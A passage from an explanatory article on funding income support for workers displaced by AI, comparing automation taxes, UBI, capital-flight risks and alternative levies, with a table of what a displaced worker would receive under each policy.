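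This automation tax raises $30 for each task that used to pay a worker $100, so even if displaced workers received all the revenue, it would replace only 30% of their lost wages. A higher tax could raise more per task, but firms would automate less, leaving fewer tasks to tax.

The basic model has one industry, one period and fixed wages, and the owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually gets smaller but doesn't disappear. If owners spent half their profits on the firms' products, the firms in this example would still automate about 61% of their tasks. The result also applies only to a UBI that pays everyone the same from general revenue. Payments made only to displaced workers would replace some of the lost sales, narrowing the gap between how much firms automate and how much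 would be best for them collectively.

The two models are compatible because Growiec and colleagues study who gets the income from machines, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study how quickly firms replace people. Profit taxes would be a good way to fund a UBI if they raised money without discouraging firms from using AI. But the result that these taxes don't affect automation assumes that firms stay in the country and keep investing.

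### Capital flight and slower growth

Owners can move capital abroad much more easily than workers can move. Growiec and colleagues warn that, unless governments cooperate, heavy capital taxes would lead to tax havens and to multinationals reporting their profits elsewhere. If a quarter of the $18 trillion in non-wage income escaped taxation, the tax rate needed for the UBI would rise from about 26% to 35%, which would give the remaining owners more reason to move their capital.

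Governments could instead tax things that are hard to move, such as land. But Growiec and colleagues cite research that puts natural resources at less than 5% of income. Even if the government took all of that income, each adult would get only about $400 a month. Governments could also tax consumption, since moving production elsewhere doesn't avoid the tax. A consumption tax also discourages investment less, but it usually takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, and it was the least popular way to fund a basic income in Germany.

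Some proposals would collect the money before companies can move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe one that would auction permits to build chips and robots and pay out the proceeds as a citizens' dividend. Another would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country, so a firm couldn't avoid paying by moving its headquarters. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) also cites research that recommends taxing activity or unusually high profits, because companies can shift ordinary profits abroad too easily.

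The United States is in a better position than most countries because so many of AI's owners live there. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares it with the United Kingdom and the European Union, which would pay foreign owners for much of their AI, and concludes that the United States needs almost the opposite policies from the other two. In the same simulations, if a government promises a UBI without enough tax revenue, its debt grows faster than the economy.

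Each person receives *t* times the average income, so slower growth would reduce every payment by the same proportion. A tax that made the country 10% poorer would cut the $18,000 payment to $16,200 unless the government raised the rate. If automation made the country 50% richer, about 12% of national income would be enough to pay $18,000. A moderate loss from taxation would therefore matter less if AI made the economy grow a lot than if it replaced workers without adding much output.

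An automation tax is more exposed to this objection because it is meant to reduce automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring incomes in money, as they do, understates the benefit of cheaper goods when AI becomes more productive. They also accept that a country acting alone could push automation abroad, and suggest charging imports, as some governments do for carbon. An automation tax may also be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics doubt whether lawmakers can define what a robot tax should cover. It is much harder to tell how many clerks a piece of office software replaced than to see that a robot on an assembly line replaced a welder.

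### What a displaced worker would get

The table shows what each policy could give someone who used to earn $60,000 and lost her job for good.

| Policy | What she would receive | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new wage, or nothing | Getting one of the remaining vacancies |
| Unemployment insurance | About $15,000 in total | Half pay for 26 weeks |
| Job guarantee | $31,200 a year | The state finding her something to do |
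| UBI | $18,000 a year | A tax of about 18% of national income |
| Participation income | $18,000 a year, if set at the same level | Officials accepting her activity |
| Dividend from half of the AI companies | About $1,500 a year | The companies being worth $20 trillion |
| Automation tax | Up to $18,000 a year | The figures in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, with all the revenue going to displaced workers |

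If she received both a UBI and a half-time guaranteed job, she would get $33,600, or 56% of her old wage. Providing both on this scale would cost about a quarter of national income, before counting the tax that recipients pay back. Leo, the 22-year-old who has never found a job, would get the same $33,600, all of it new income.
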